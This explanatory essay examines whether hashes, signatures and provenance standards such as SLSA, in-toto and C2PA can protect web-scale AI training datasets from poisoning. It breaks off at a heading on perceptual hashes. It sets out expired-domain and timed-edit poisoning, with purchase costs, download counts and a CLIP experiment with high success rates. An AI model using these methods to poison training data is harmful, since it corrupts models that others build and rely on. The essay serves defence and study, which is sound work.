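# Can supply chain attestation protect training datasets from poisoning?

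## How are training datasets assembled, and what does an attestation prove?

Data poisoning means placing content in a training dataset so that models trained on it misbehave in a way the attacker wants. A poisoned classifier might mislabel one chosen photograph and handle the rest normally. The risk grew as developers moved from small, hand-checked datasets to collections of billions of items from the open web, where anyone can publish a page and whoever controls a page can change it. Software engineers have an older, related problem, because a program passes through many machines and people between its author and its user, and an attacker can alter it at any step. They address this with supply chain attestation, which uses signed statements about where a file came from and how it was made. Software can check these statements automatically. Whether attestation can also protect training data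 depends on how people assemble datasets and what a signed statement proves.

### From web page to model

Many large text datasets start from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages and publishes a new archive about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) describes an archive of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, collected in two weeks. A person looking at one page a second without stopping would need 68 years to see them all, so software has to do nearly all of any checking.

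*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the next steps in unusual detail. The developers extracted the plain text of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Filters then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or full of repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near copies cut it to about 9.7 billion. One classifier scored the remaining documents for quality, another sorted them by topic, and the developers drew a final training mix that favoured high-scoring documents. The mix came to about six trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), three quarters of them from web pages and the rest from academic PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia.

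Only about one crawled document in eighty passed the filters, which select by web address, length, language, repetition and resemblance to texts that the developers had picked as good examples. None of the filters is designed to find pages written to influence a model.

Image datasets are assembled in a similar way. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the best-known example, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION. Its makers searched Common Crawl's files for image tags with alt-text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture, and downloaded the images. They discarded images under five kilobytes and texts under five characters, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, to keep only the pairs above a threshold. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that about 90 per cent failed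 this last test and some 5.85 billion remained. It adds that LAION replaced the dataset with a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs after links to suspected child abuse material were found in it.

### Index datasets and snapshot datasets

LAION published its image datasets as lists of web addresses, without the images. The release of *LAION-400M* (2021) contained image addresses with captions and other metadata, numerical summaries of the images, and img2dataset, a tool for downloading the images. A dataset in this form is called an index dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) lists storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for curators (the people or organisations that compile and publish datasets) to use this form. The images behind LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, many show private people, and most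 belong to someone else. An index dataset leaves each image on its host's server, where the host can still take it down.

The drawback is that the user trains on a different set of files from the one CLIP scored. Every user downloads the files again, perhaps years later, from whoever then controls the address.

A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of content as it stood at a certain time. Wikipedia is the standard example. Its rules forbid crawlers from scraping the live site, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, instead offers complete copies, called dumps, for download. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page lists these as monthly. The foundation ended an additional mid-month run in January 2026, as recorded in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026).

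Everyone who downloads a given dump should get the same text. The dump also stays in use long after the live articles have changed. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3 dates from March 2023, more than two and a half years before the model appeared. If an editor deleted a sentence an hour after the dump was made, the dump still contains it. Common Crawl's archives are snapshots too, and LAION compiled its lists of image addresses from them, so a single picture's address can pass through both kinds of dataset before it reaches a model.

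### Three routes for poison

Index datasets are vulnerable to expired-domain poisoning, in which an attacker buys a lapsed web domain that the dataset still lists and serves different content from it. This is a type of split-view poisoning, the term for any attack where someone downloading from a listed address receives different content from what the curator saw. Snapshot datasets are vulnerable to snapshot-timing poisoning, in which an attacker makes a malicious edit just before the curator copies a site, so that the copy keeps the edit after moderators revert it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and showed that both it and expired-domain poisoning were practical. Either kind of dataset can also contain source-malicious content, which was already harmful when the curator first collected it.

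The defences depend heavily on whether the curator ever held a clean version. After an attacker takes over an expired domain, a check can compare the file the attacker serves with the one the curator saw. A well-timed edit, or a page that was malicious from the start, goes into the curator's own copy, so a comparison with that copy finds nothing wrong.

### One image file, step by step

Suppose an index dataset lists the web address of a photograph with the caption "lighthouse at dusk". The curator fetched the file in spring. A developer fetches a file from the same address in autumn and wants to know whether it is the same one.

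The developer can use a cryptographic hash to check whether the downloaded file is the one the curator listed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The common choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit of the lighthouse file gives a completely different digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) names two properties that make such functions useful for security: it is hard to find an input that produces a given digest, and hard to find two inputs that share one. If the curator published the lighthouse's digest next to its address, the developer can compare it with the digest of the downloaded file. If they match, the bytes are, for all practical purposes, the same. A mismatch doesn't show why the files differ. An attacker may have swapped the picture, or the site's owner may have compressed it to save bandwidth.

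Dataset pipelines already compute billions of digests for routine tasks such as removing duplicates. For *CuraWeb* (2026), an English text dataset, the developers hashed 184.9 billion documents with SHA-256 to find exact copies, and kept 41.4 billion. But a digest helps a downloader only if the curator publishes it, and it can verify only the bytes that were hashed. One release of LAION-5B included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these covered the text of the address and the caption. In the lighthouse example, such a hash would confirm that the list still reads "lighthouse at dusk", even if the picture had been replaced.

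A Merkle tree combines billions of digests into one, so the curator doesn't have to handle them individually. The curator hashes each image, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, is left. For 5.85 billion images that takes 33 rounds of pairing, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Any change to the lighthouse image changes the root. To prove that the image belongs under a given root, the curator only needs to supply the 33 neighbouring digests along its path, which take up about a kilobyte.

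The developer still has to trust the published digest. An attacker who can alter the list can substitute the digest of a replacement picture, and the comparison will succeed. A digital signature lets the developer detect this change. The curator uses a private key to sign the lighthouse picture's digest, or the root for the whole dataset, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest.

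The signature ties the lighthouse to someone who vouched for it, but doesn't record what they vouched for. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard with graded requirements for proving how software was built. It describes a bare signature as carrying a single bit of metadata, whose meaning the signer and verifier must agree on separately. The curator's signature might mean "we downloaded this", "this passed our filter", or "we have the right to use this".

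An attestation is a signed statement about a file. A common format comes from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which gives the digests of the files it concerns; a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim; and usually a predicate, which contains the claim itself. A signed envelope contains the statement. For the lighthouse image, the subject would be the image's digest, and the predicate might record the address, the date of retrieval and the software that fetched the file. Verifiers match the subject by digest alone, so the attestation still applies if the file is renamed, but not if its contents change.

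A predicate can contain provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. in-toto supplies the container and SLSA specifies the contents: the platform that ran a process, the type of process, the parameters that the user set and, where known, the inputs with their digests. For example, if the curator shrinks the lighthouse image to 256 pixels square before storing it, the subject is the smaller image, the process is the resizing script, the parameter is the size, and the inputs include the original file's digest.

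SLSA also grades how hard such a record is to forge. At Build Level 1, the record need only exist, and forging it is trivial. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs it. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate jobs from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. Even Level 3, currently the highest, requires only a best effort to list the inputs. An incomplete list matters more for a dataset than for most programs, because a dataset's users mostly want to know about its inputs.

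Google ran into the same difficulty. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta et al., 2024) says that data provenance did not yet convey the integrity of the data. It leaves open how detailed the provenance should be. It could note only a dataset's address, or it could cryptographically encode every record in the dataset, so that someone could check whether training had used a particular example.

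Signed attestations can also differ from one recipient to the next. A curator, or someone who stole the curator's credentials, could sign one digest of the lighthouse for most users and another for a single laboratory, and both signatures would be valid. A transparency log, which is a public record that accepts additions but no changes or deletions, makes this detectable. If users refuse any attestation missing from the log, the laboratory's digest has to appear there, where the curator or anyone else can notice it.

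The log also makes it possible to sign without long-term keys, which can be lost or stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service backed by the Open Source Security Foundation, ties signatures to accounts instead. In the procedure described in Sigstore's *Overview*, the curator's software creates a new key pair and presents proof of a login, such as an email account, to a certificate authority named Fulcio. Fulcio checks the proof and issues a certificate that binds the public key to that account. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page. The software signs the lighthouse's digest, enters the digest, signature and certificate in a log named Rekor, and discards the private key. By autumn the certificate has long expired, but the dated log entry shows that it was valid at the time of signing. The developer's software checks the signature, the account, the certificate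 and the entry in Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected unless outsiders monitor the logs.

So far the developer is trusting the curator, or the platform, about what happened to the picture. A reproducible build lets others check, because it yields the same output, bit for bit, when anyone repeats it on the same inputs. If the resizing script is reproducible, the developer can run it on the original lighthouse picture and see whether the result has the digest in the attestation. SLSA uses the phrase "verified reproducible" only when two or more independent build platforms corroborate the result, and notes that the same attack can compromise all platforms that share a vulnerability. Rebuilding a whole web dataset is much more work than resizing one picture, partly because the web will have changed.

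### Integrity and origin, not truth or harmlessness

Suppose the lighthouse picture was poisoned from the start, and the attacker posted it before the curator's crawler arrived. The hash matches because nobody has changed the file. The curator's signature is genuine, the attestation gives the correct address and date, the log contains one consistent entry, and everyone who repeats the resizing gets the same small picture. The developer's checks all succeed, and they ensure that the poisoned picture arrives unaltered.

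An attestation can contain false claims, or it can accurately describe harmful data. Kainan and Hershman (2026) observe in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows who produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. In the lighthouse example, every claim is true, but the picture is still harmful. LAION-5B is a real dataset with the same problem. If LAION had hashed every image and signed the original list, the links to suspected abuse material would have had correct hashes and a valid signature.

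Provenance is useful once someone has found the poison by other means. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that developers can use records of what went into each model to identify which models to examine and retrain. Finding the poison is a different task, and SLSA explicitly excludes both code quality and organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. It aims to ensure that a review of source code still applies to the program users run. This presupposes that a review took place, and the closest thing to one for the lighthouse is a CLIP score, which measures how well the caption fits the picture.

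## Which attackers do attestation systems assume, and which ones poison datasets?

Software companies developed attestation to defend against attackers who break into systems such as code repositories, build servers or download sites. Someone can often poison a web dataset without breaking into anything. A threat model describes an attacker and what the attacker can reach. The threat models behind SLSA, in-toto and C2PA (a standard for signing media files) overlap only slightly with the one Carlini and colleagues use for poisoning.

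### SLSA: tampering between author and user

SLSA version 1.2 sorts threats by where the attacker strikes, from the producer who writes the software, through the repository, build and distribution channel, to the person who installs it. It divides its requirements into two tracks.

The Build track covers attackers who act after the code is written, by building from an unofficial copy of it, interfering with the build, or swapping the finished package on its way to the user. One of SLSA's examples is the attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders took over the build platform and added malicious behaviour to every build. The defence is to compare a package's provenance with what the user expects, for instance that it came from the official repository, and to reject the package if they don't match.

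The Source track, new in version 1.2, covers how code enters the repository. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds a permanent history with evidence of who made each change and when. Level 3 requires the repository to continuously enforce the organisation's own rules, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change to the protected code. The track is meant for attacks like the break-in at the PHP programming language's code server, where attackers inserted two malicious changes.

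Some attackers fall outside both tracks. The specification's example of a malicious producer is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. SLSA has no direct remedy for malicious producers and advises users to find another basis for trust, such as a large and active user base or the producer's legal and reputational incentives. It also has no remedy for two reviewers who collude, a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, or a change made to look harmless. Typosquatting, in which an attacker uploads a malicious package under a name close to that of a popular one, is also out of scope. Like dataset poisoners, malicious producers and typosquatters don't need stolen access, because they publish something and wait for others to collect it.

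It is also unclear how SLSA would classify a web page. SLSA defines a "source" as something that people directly authored or reviewed, and provenance goes back no further. If a crawled page counts as a source, its provenance starts with the page and doesn't cover how the content was produced. If the page counts as a dependency, meaning a package that someone else produced, version 1.2 doesn't explicitly address threats from dependencies, but it suggests applying SLSA to each one in turn. That would have helped with event-stream, where an attacker gained control of an innocuous software component and published a malicious version without updating its source code. The component's provenance would have exposed the mismatch, but an image on a stranger's server normally has no provenance to check.

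SLSA has no track for datasets or models. As of early December 2026, the working draft of SLSA's *Tracks* has four tracks: Build, Source, Build Environment and Dependency. SLSA's *Current activities* lists the last two as work in progress. The Dependency track comes closest to a dataset curator's problem, since it grades how an organisation takes in other people's software. Its top level, "Screened", means that nobody can bypass the intake platform and that a hostile component can't falsify the record of its own arrival. The draft leaves the choice of scans to each organisation, so a curator could follow it fully and still admit a poisoned page, with an accurate record of its arrival.

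The missing track may matter less than it seems. Google (2023) argued on its security blog that machine learning needs no extension of SLSA, because training a model is a kind of build and the existing rules apply. In the same post, Google conceded that SLSA needed more work on describing dependencies such as datasets. Better descriptions would help a developer find out which pages went into a dataset, but wouldn't provide any reason to trust those pages.

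### in-toto: named people carrying out agreed steps

In in-toto, attestations are evidence that the right people carried out the right steps. The *in-toto security self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, illustrates the need for this evidence with an attack on the Linux Mint operating system. Intruders on Linux Mint's web server redirected visitors to a modified disk image. Every package in the image was signed, but users didn't verify the image as a whole, and the attackers assembled a botnet of a hundred machines within a couple of hours.

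To prevent this, the project's owner signs a file called a layout, which specifies the steps of the supply chain, the public keys that may sign for each step, and how files pass from one step to the next. The parties who carry out the steps, called functionaries, sign evidence of what they did. According to in-toto's documentation, a functionary is "uniquely identified by the public key". The scheme therefore assumes that whoever holds the key is the party the owner chose, and that this party reports the step truthfully. Someone who steals a key can sign false evidence for any step the layout assigns to that key, but not for other steps. Functionaries may also delegate, so an owner can end up relying on parties someone else chose.

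A weak layout, such as one that skips code review and builds on an untrusted server, is still valid, and in-toto's specification leaves users and other tools to reject it. An attacker can also present an older layout that hasn't expired, perhaps one from before the owner added a check. The specification recommends a separate system, The Update Framework, to make sure users have the right layout.

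For a web dataset, a layout might list fetching, text extraction, filtering and deduplication, with the signing keys on the curator's machines. An attacker who writes a web page has no key and performs none of these steps, so a poisoned page can pass through all of them with valid signatures on accurate records.

### C2PA: a claim about poisoning, and its reach

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records, called Content Credentials, to photographs, videos and other files. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's hash in a Content Credential, and claims that users can then verify that the dataset "has not been modified by a data poisoning attack".

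The claim is correct for a single file that changes after signing. If someone adds a thousand poisoned examples to a signed file, the hash no longer matches. But the guidance defines data poisoning more broadly, as adding malicious data to a training set or modifying data already in it. By that definition, an attacker whose examples were in the file before the curator signed it has also poisoned the dataset, yet the hash still matches. C2PA goes further in a passage on models, promising "secure predictions" from a model trained on protected data and software, provided that nobody then tampers with the model. That doesn't follow, because the data may have been poisoned before it was protected.

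A paper that the guidance cites helps explain the optimism. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane consider training data that insiders alter, or that someone intercepts and changes as it crosses a network. In their design, the dataset's creator hashes the data and signs a manifest (a list of hashes with descriptive information). The model's developer checks the data against the manifest before training. This works if the creator starts with clean data and the only threats are insiders and interception. Stokes and colleagues offer hashing as an alternative to statistical detectors, which produce false alarms and miss some attacks. Comparing hashes produces practically no such errors, but it doesn't look for harmful content, as the detectors do.

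For datasets made up of many files, C2PA's guidance describes a signed list that pairs each file's address with its hash. With such a list, someone downloading an index dataset could notice that an address now returns a different picture. The guidance also allows individual media files to carry their own credentials. These would show who signed a picture, which is some help against impostors, but a malicious publisher can sign a picture too.

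### The poisoner's threat model

Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled attacker with little money. The attacker can change what a small number of web addresses return, but can't edit captions or add or remove addresses in the dataset. The attacker knows nothing about the curator or the downloading software beyond the list of addresses, which the curator has published. Curators, maintainers and downloaders are all honest and don't help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues also exclude hacking into websites and interfering with unencrypted traffic, noting that these would only make their attacks more successful.

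An attacker can poison a dataset by controlling a small number of addresses. Earlier experiments cited by Carlini and colleagues found that some attacks work when the attacker controls 0.001 per cent of the training data, which is 4,000 images in a dataset of 400 million.

Two further assumptions concern the defenders. Users of index datasets don't compare the files they download with cryptographic hashes of the originals, and curators of snapshot datasets need some time to detect a malicious change. If that time is Δ and the curator copies a page at time *t*, an edit made between *t* − Δ and *t* can enter the copy unnoticed. On Wikipedia, Δ is the time editors take to revert vandalism, a few minutes on average.

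Suppose a curator signs a finished dataset on 1 June. The dataset already contains a malicious publisher's web page, which the crawler collected in April, and an encyclopedia article that an attacker edited minutes before the curator copied it in May, so the signature covers both. In September, somebody buys a lapsed domain that appears in the dataset's list of addresses and serves different pictures from it. A signature over the list stays valid because the list hasn't changed. The swap is detectable only if the curator also signed hashes of the pictures. None of these attackers opened the curator's storage, stole a key or altered a signed file.

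Much of the design of attestation frameworks addresses insiders and stolen credentials. Carlini and colleagues instead rule insiders out and assume an attacker who can publish without approval, which software repositories usually don't let strangers do. Under SLSA's Source track, an untrusted person may propose a change but may not approve one. On the open web, a stranger can publish a page immediately, and on Wikipedia most checking happens after an edit is already visible.

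### Google's map from software to AI

The April 2024 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues on Google's practice is the most detailed attempt to apply the software threat model to AI. They treat training as a build, with the training code, software framework and datasets as its sources and dependencies and the model as the finished package. Cleaning or extending a dataset is also a build, with a new dataset as its package. An attacker might poison incoming data, attack the training platform, exploit a flaw in the framework, or replace a model in storage, and each of these risks has a counterpart in ordinary software.

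Google's defences grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, the controls that decide which programs may run on its internal computing clusters. Google first designed these controls to stop insiders, and in 2021 it published a version for other organisations, which became SLSA. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim that the internal system and SLSA address nearly every risk they discuss, and that a catalogue of datasets and models can handle the rest. However, they acknowledge that AI development doesn't fit this approach in every respect.

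Dataset versioning is weak because people may clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number, whereas programmers keep code in systems that record every change. Two teams can therefore use different files when they train on what is nominally the same dataset. This looks fixable, at least inside one company, because Google's catalogue gives every dataset version a unique identifier and records its SHA-256 hash. The paper adds that signatures work better for datasets that a team imports and stores at intervals than for records that systems write continuously, such as search logs.

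Training is also hard to sandbox, that is, to restrict to declared inputs. It runs for a long time on specialised hardware, often across several systems, and engineers can add new data during a run. That makes the higher SLSA levels difficult to reach. Google was exploring whether it could reconstruct a run's inputs from logs of which files each job had read. A complete list would be valuable against an insider who slips in extra data, but it would do little against a poisoned web page that entered the dataset by the normal route, because that page would be listed like any other input.

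Human review is the more serious difference between code and data. Google's internal rules require several people to approve a code change, but Chaudhuri and colleagues write that reviewing data with high confidence after every transformation could be expensive or infeasible. It seems infeasible for web data, given the size of a single Common Crawl archive and the two reviewers that SLSA's Source Level 4 requires. Without review, a build that faithfully preserves its inputs will keep any poisoned data that strangers added to them.

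The claim to cover nearly every risk therefore needs a qualification, which is in the paper itself. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that an organisation can detect poisoning by insiders if it tracks its data cleaning in provenance documents. For poison that arrives from outside, they recommend cleaning the data early. Cleaning means examining the contents, so the defence against the attacker whom Carlini and colleagues describe depends on filters, which the attestation only records.

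### Should datasets be signed?

The 2024 paper listed this among its open questions for the industry, although Google was already planning to offer dataset signing to "reduce the opportunity window for data poisoning". Signing can only reduce this window because it protects against tampering between signing and use, but not against poisoning before the dataset is signed.

Most people working on the question have since come to answer yes, but they started with models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool for signing models under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and named datasets as the next step. A talk at SciPy (2025) described how the same tool could cover a model and its datasets in a single manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also covered only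 models but said the approach would extend to datasets once the software was ready.

Dataset signing was planned but still not ready in July 2026, although NVIDIA was already signing the models on its hub. Mihai Maruseac, who co-authored Google's paper and leads OpenSSF's AI working group, discussed the work on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He expected the signing itself to need little change besides the label that identifies what the signature covers, because the tool treats a model as a collection of files and a dataset is one too. The harder problem was combining many attestations about one model in a single file. One proposal put each signature on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could remove a signature by deleting its line.

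Governments have meanwhile favoured inventories. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that software bills of materials (lists of a program's components) should include AI models and the data they depend on. The G7's cybersecurity agencies have since backed bills of materials for AI. Koch (2026) cautions in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that such a list establishes what a system contains but does not prove that the system is safe.

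The format of these statements also allows claims that an artifact has a certain property, such as a score on a test, which CoSAI distinguishes from claims about integrity and provenance. A curator could in principle sign a claim that a dataset had passed a particular search for poison. Users would then know who ran the search and on which files, and could stop trusting that signer if the claim proved false, but detection would still depend on the quality of the search.

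### Six attackers compared

The table compares the attackers who poison datasets with those the frameworks were built to address. An attacker is "in scope" if a framework is designed to address that attacker, or if the framework's records can expose what the attacker changed.

| Attacker | What the attacker changes | Stage | Framework with this attacker in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain owner | The file at a listed address | After the curator publishes the list, before a user downloads | C2PA, if the signed list includes a hash of each file |
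| Timed editor | A page on a site that others moderate | Just before the curator copies the site | None, unless the site itself requires review before publication, as in SLSA Source Level 4 |
| Malicious publisher | The attacker's own page | Before the curator collects it | None; SLSA has no remedy for malicious producers |
| Tamperer in storage or transit | The finished dataset | After signing, before use | SLSA Build track, in-toto, C2PA |
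| Dishonest curator | The dataset's contents, or the claims about them | During compilation or at signing | None for the contents; SLSA Build Levels 2 and 3 make some false claims harder |
| Intruder in the pipeline | The processing code, or files between steps | During compilation | SLSA Build and Source tracks, in-toto; C2PA for changes to signed software |

The dishonest curator's row covers an organisation that is dishonest as a whole, which is a different case from a single bad employee. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders in an organisation that users otherwise trust, for example by requiring a colleague to approve each change, but this doesn't help if the colleague is dishonest too. From Build Level 2, a hosted build platform generates the provenance itself, so the curator can't easily claim to have run a different process. But the curator can poison a dataset without lying about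 the process, by choosing poisoned pages as the input. The platform then accurately records that it processed them.

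## Can hashes and signatures stop expired-domain poisoning?

Poisoners who buy expired domains should be the easiest to catch, because the curator once had the original file and could have published its hash for downloaders to check. But websites also change their images for harmless reasons, so a strict hash check discards a lot of good data, and the usual download tools don't check hashes unless the user turns that option on.

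### What a new owner can change

The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee to a registrar, a company that sells names, and when the payments stop, anyone can take the name over. The new owner controls what every address under that name returns. Links across the web still point there, and people have exploited that leftover trust for years. Carlini and colleagues cite cases of buyers using lapsed domains to spread malware, steal user data or take over email addresses.

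In an index dataset, the new owner of an expired domain can replace a picture but not its caption, which is in the curator's list. Suppose the domain that hosted the lighthouse photograph expires, and a stranger buys it and puts a different picture at the old address. Everyone who later downloads the dataset stores the stranger's picture with the caption "lighthouse at dusk". The stranger doesn't need to know when people will download it, because the picture stays up for as long as the stranger pays for the domain.

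### Costs and downloads in 2022 and 2023

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten published datasets an attacker could have controlled by buying expired domains. Seven of the datasets contained captioned images, and three older ones contained celebrities' faces. The researchers counted a domain as expired if it had no record in the domain name system, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. Expired domains accounted for 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48 per cent of those in PubFig, a face dataset from 2010. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

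The share an attacker could buy was smaller. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year to control at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images), or at least 0.01 per cent of COYO-700M, which has 747 million images.

New datasets were vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that at least 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. The curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some of the sites they visited early had disappeared by the time they finished.

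This kind of attack only reaches people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the expired domains. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests from August 2022. To exclude ordinary web crawling, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this measure, they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with "not found", so nobody received altered data.

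The true number was probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several machines or took only part of a dataset, as most people do with the billion-image datasets.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. For Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset from 2018, they could compare against the original images. Among domains with more than ten images, only one fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence that neither dataset had suffered a large attack by then, but the search could have missed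 a small one, since LAION-400M covers 5.6 million domains.

### Training a model on altered images

An attacker who controls some of the images succeeds only if a model learns the wrong thing from them. Earlier experiments poisoned datasets of three million images and let the attacker write the captions. A domain buyer would have to poison a dataset a hundred times larger without being able to change the captions.

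Carlini and colleagues tested this by altering 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on the result. The images already had captions that suited the attack, and came from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. In one version, they tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture, and succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. In another, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

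One thousand images is 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The misclassification test covered ten categories and one fairly small model design, so the exact success rates may differ for other models. Still, the attack needed only a fortieth as many images as $60 could control, although not all of those would have had useful captions.

### Dead links in 2025

These prices and counts are now several years old. The closest later measurement is of dead links, which are easier to count than domains for sale. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images from a dataset-design competition called DataComp. It reports that 21.4 per cent of a random sample of 12.8 million images failed to download in April 2025, though all had been available when the curators finished collecting in March 2023.

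About 1.5 million of the failures, or 12 per cent of the sample, were on sites that returned no images at all. Any expired domain without a new owner would be in this group, but so would many working sites, because some refused the download software and the largest of them displayed a login page. The share an attacker could have bought was therefore below 12 per cent, and probably far below, given that Carlini and colleagues had found that at most 1.5 per cent of images in the captioned datasets they studied were on expired domains.

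*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* also reports that people have crawled CommonPool over two million times. This suggests that people still download from old lists, though the crawls are very unlikely to have all been complete copies, since the full set of images takes up 450 terabytes according to DataComp.

### The hash check

Carlini and colleagues propose checking every image in a dataset by its hash. The curator publishes the hash of each image as first collected, and the downloader discards any file whose hash differs.

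The check also works against other kinds of split-view poisoning, such as when an intruder breaks into a website and changes a file, because it detects the change regardless of who made it or how. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from the NSA and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends the same procedure to curators and downloaders.

Some datasets use an older hash function, MD5. Cryptographers can easily produce two files with the same MD5 hash, but they still have no practical way to match a file that somebody else made earlier, as a domain buyer would have to. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on damaging image classifiers through barely visible changes to their training images, therefore overstates the danger to images already in a dataset when it warns that it may be easy to make a poisoned file match an existing MD5 hash. MD5's weakness does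 matter if the same person made both the original and the substitute, a problem that SHA-256 avoids.

More importantly, *Trainwreck* points out that hashes are useful only if they come from a copy known to be clean. For an index dataset, that means the file the curator saw. Suppose the curator adds hashes a year after the first crawl by downloading every image again. If the lighthouse's domain has changed hands in the meantime, the list will contain the hash of the stranger's picture, and every later check will accept that picture and reject the real photograph.

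LAION-400M's curators now publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. Carlini and colleagues report that they couldn't get the original image files because nobody had saved them, so the hashes presumably come from a later download. If so, they protect only against domains that change hands after that download.

### What certificates and signatures add

HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, doesn't reveal that a domain has changed hands. When a downloader connects, the server presents a certificate showing that its operator controls the domain now. The buyer of a lapsed domain can get a certificate like any other owner. Carlini and colleagues got one from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service, for each domain they bought. HTTPS would stop someone on the network from altering the lighthouse picture in transit, but it wouldn't stop the new owner from replacing it. According to Hash Archive, a website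 that records the hashes of files at public addresses, hashes from a third party can reveal a compromised server or a file that the site's owner has quietly changed, even when the site uses HTTPS.

The hashes have to come from a source the downloader can trust. Transloadit's programming tutorial *Verify downloads with cURL and b2sum* says that a checksum from the same untrusted mirror as the download "adds no trustworthy reference". A list signed by the curator provides that reference, and the signature also protects the captions and addresses, which the image hashes don't cover.

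Against the domain buyer, who leaves the list alone, plain image hashes are enough and a signature adds nothing.

NSA and its partners advise whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision. A curator could then remove suspicious addresses, and users could tell the new list from a forgery. A signed attestation could also record when the curator fetched each image and computed its hash. For LAION-400M, these dates would show users how long its images went unprotected.

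### Conceptual Captions: what a strict check discards

Checking hashes can discard much of a dataset. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded the images in Conceptual Captions 3M again from their original addresses and compared them with the copies Google first downloaded in 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, which had changed in some way.

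A strict check would therefore keep a third of the original dataset. Dead links account for 400,000 of the missing images, and the check rejects the other 1.8 million, which is 62 per cent of the images still available. A website that compresses or crops its pictures, or uploads sharper versions, changes every hash, even though a person might not notice any difference.

Hardly any of the rejected images are likely to be poisoned. In the same dataset, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.08 per cent of the images, or about 2,600, for $1,000. If the attacker had replaced all of these, the check would have caught every one, but it would also have discarded nearly 700 other images for each poisoned one. A developer who needs as much data as possible has a reason to leave the check off, particularly since nobody has found a real attack.

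The loss would be smaller for a dataset only a few months old, but how much smaller is unclear. Carlini and colleagues didn't have the original LAION-400M files, so they couldn't compare hashes. They compared CLIP's numerical summaries of the images instead and counted 175 million altered images by April 2022, about five months after the release they used as a baseline. By August the count was only 183 million. If websites had changed 175 million images in the first five months, they would probably have changed more than 8 million in the next four, so some of the apparent changes may come from how the copies were processed.

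NSA and its partners suggest a way to recover some of the rejected images. The curator would periodically download the dataset again, check any image that had changed, and either remove it from the list or flag it for review. If the new version is harmless, the curator could presumably publish its hash. But at one image a second, one person would need about three months of full working days to check the 1.8 million altered images in Conceptual Captions, and 24 years for the 175 million in LAION-400M. Software could do it faster, but the result would then depend on how well it recognises poison, which is the problem that hashes were meant to avoid.

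### Perceptual hashes

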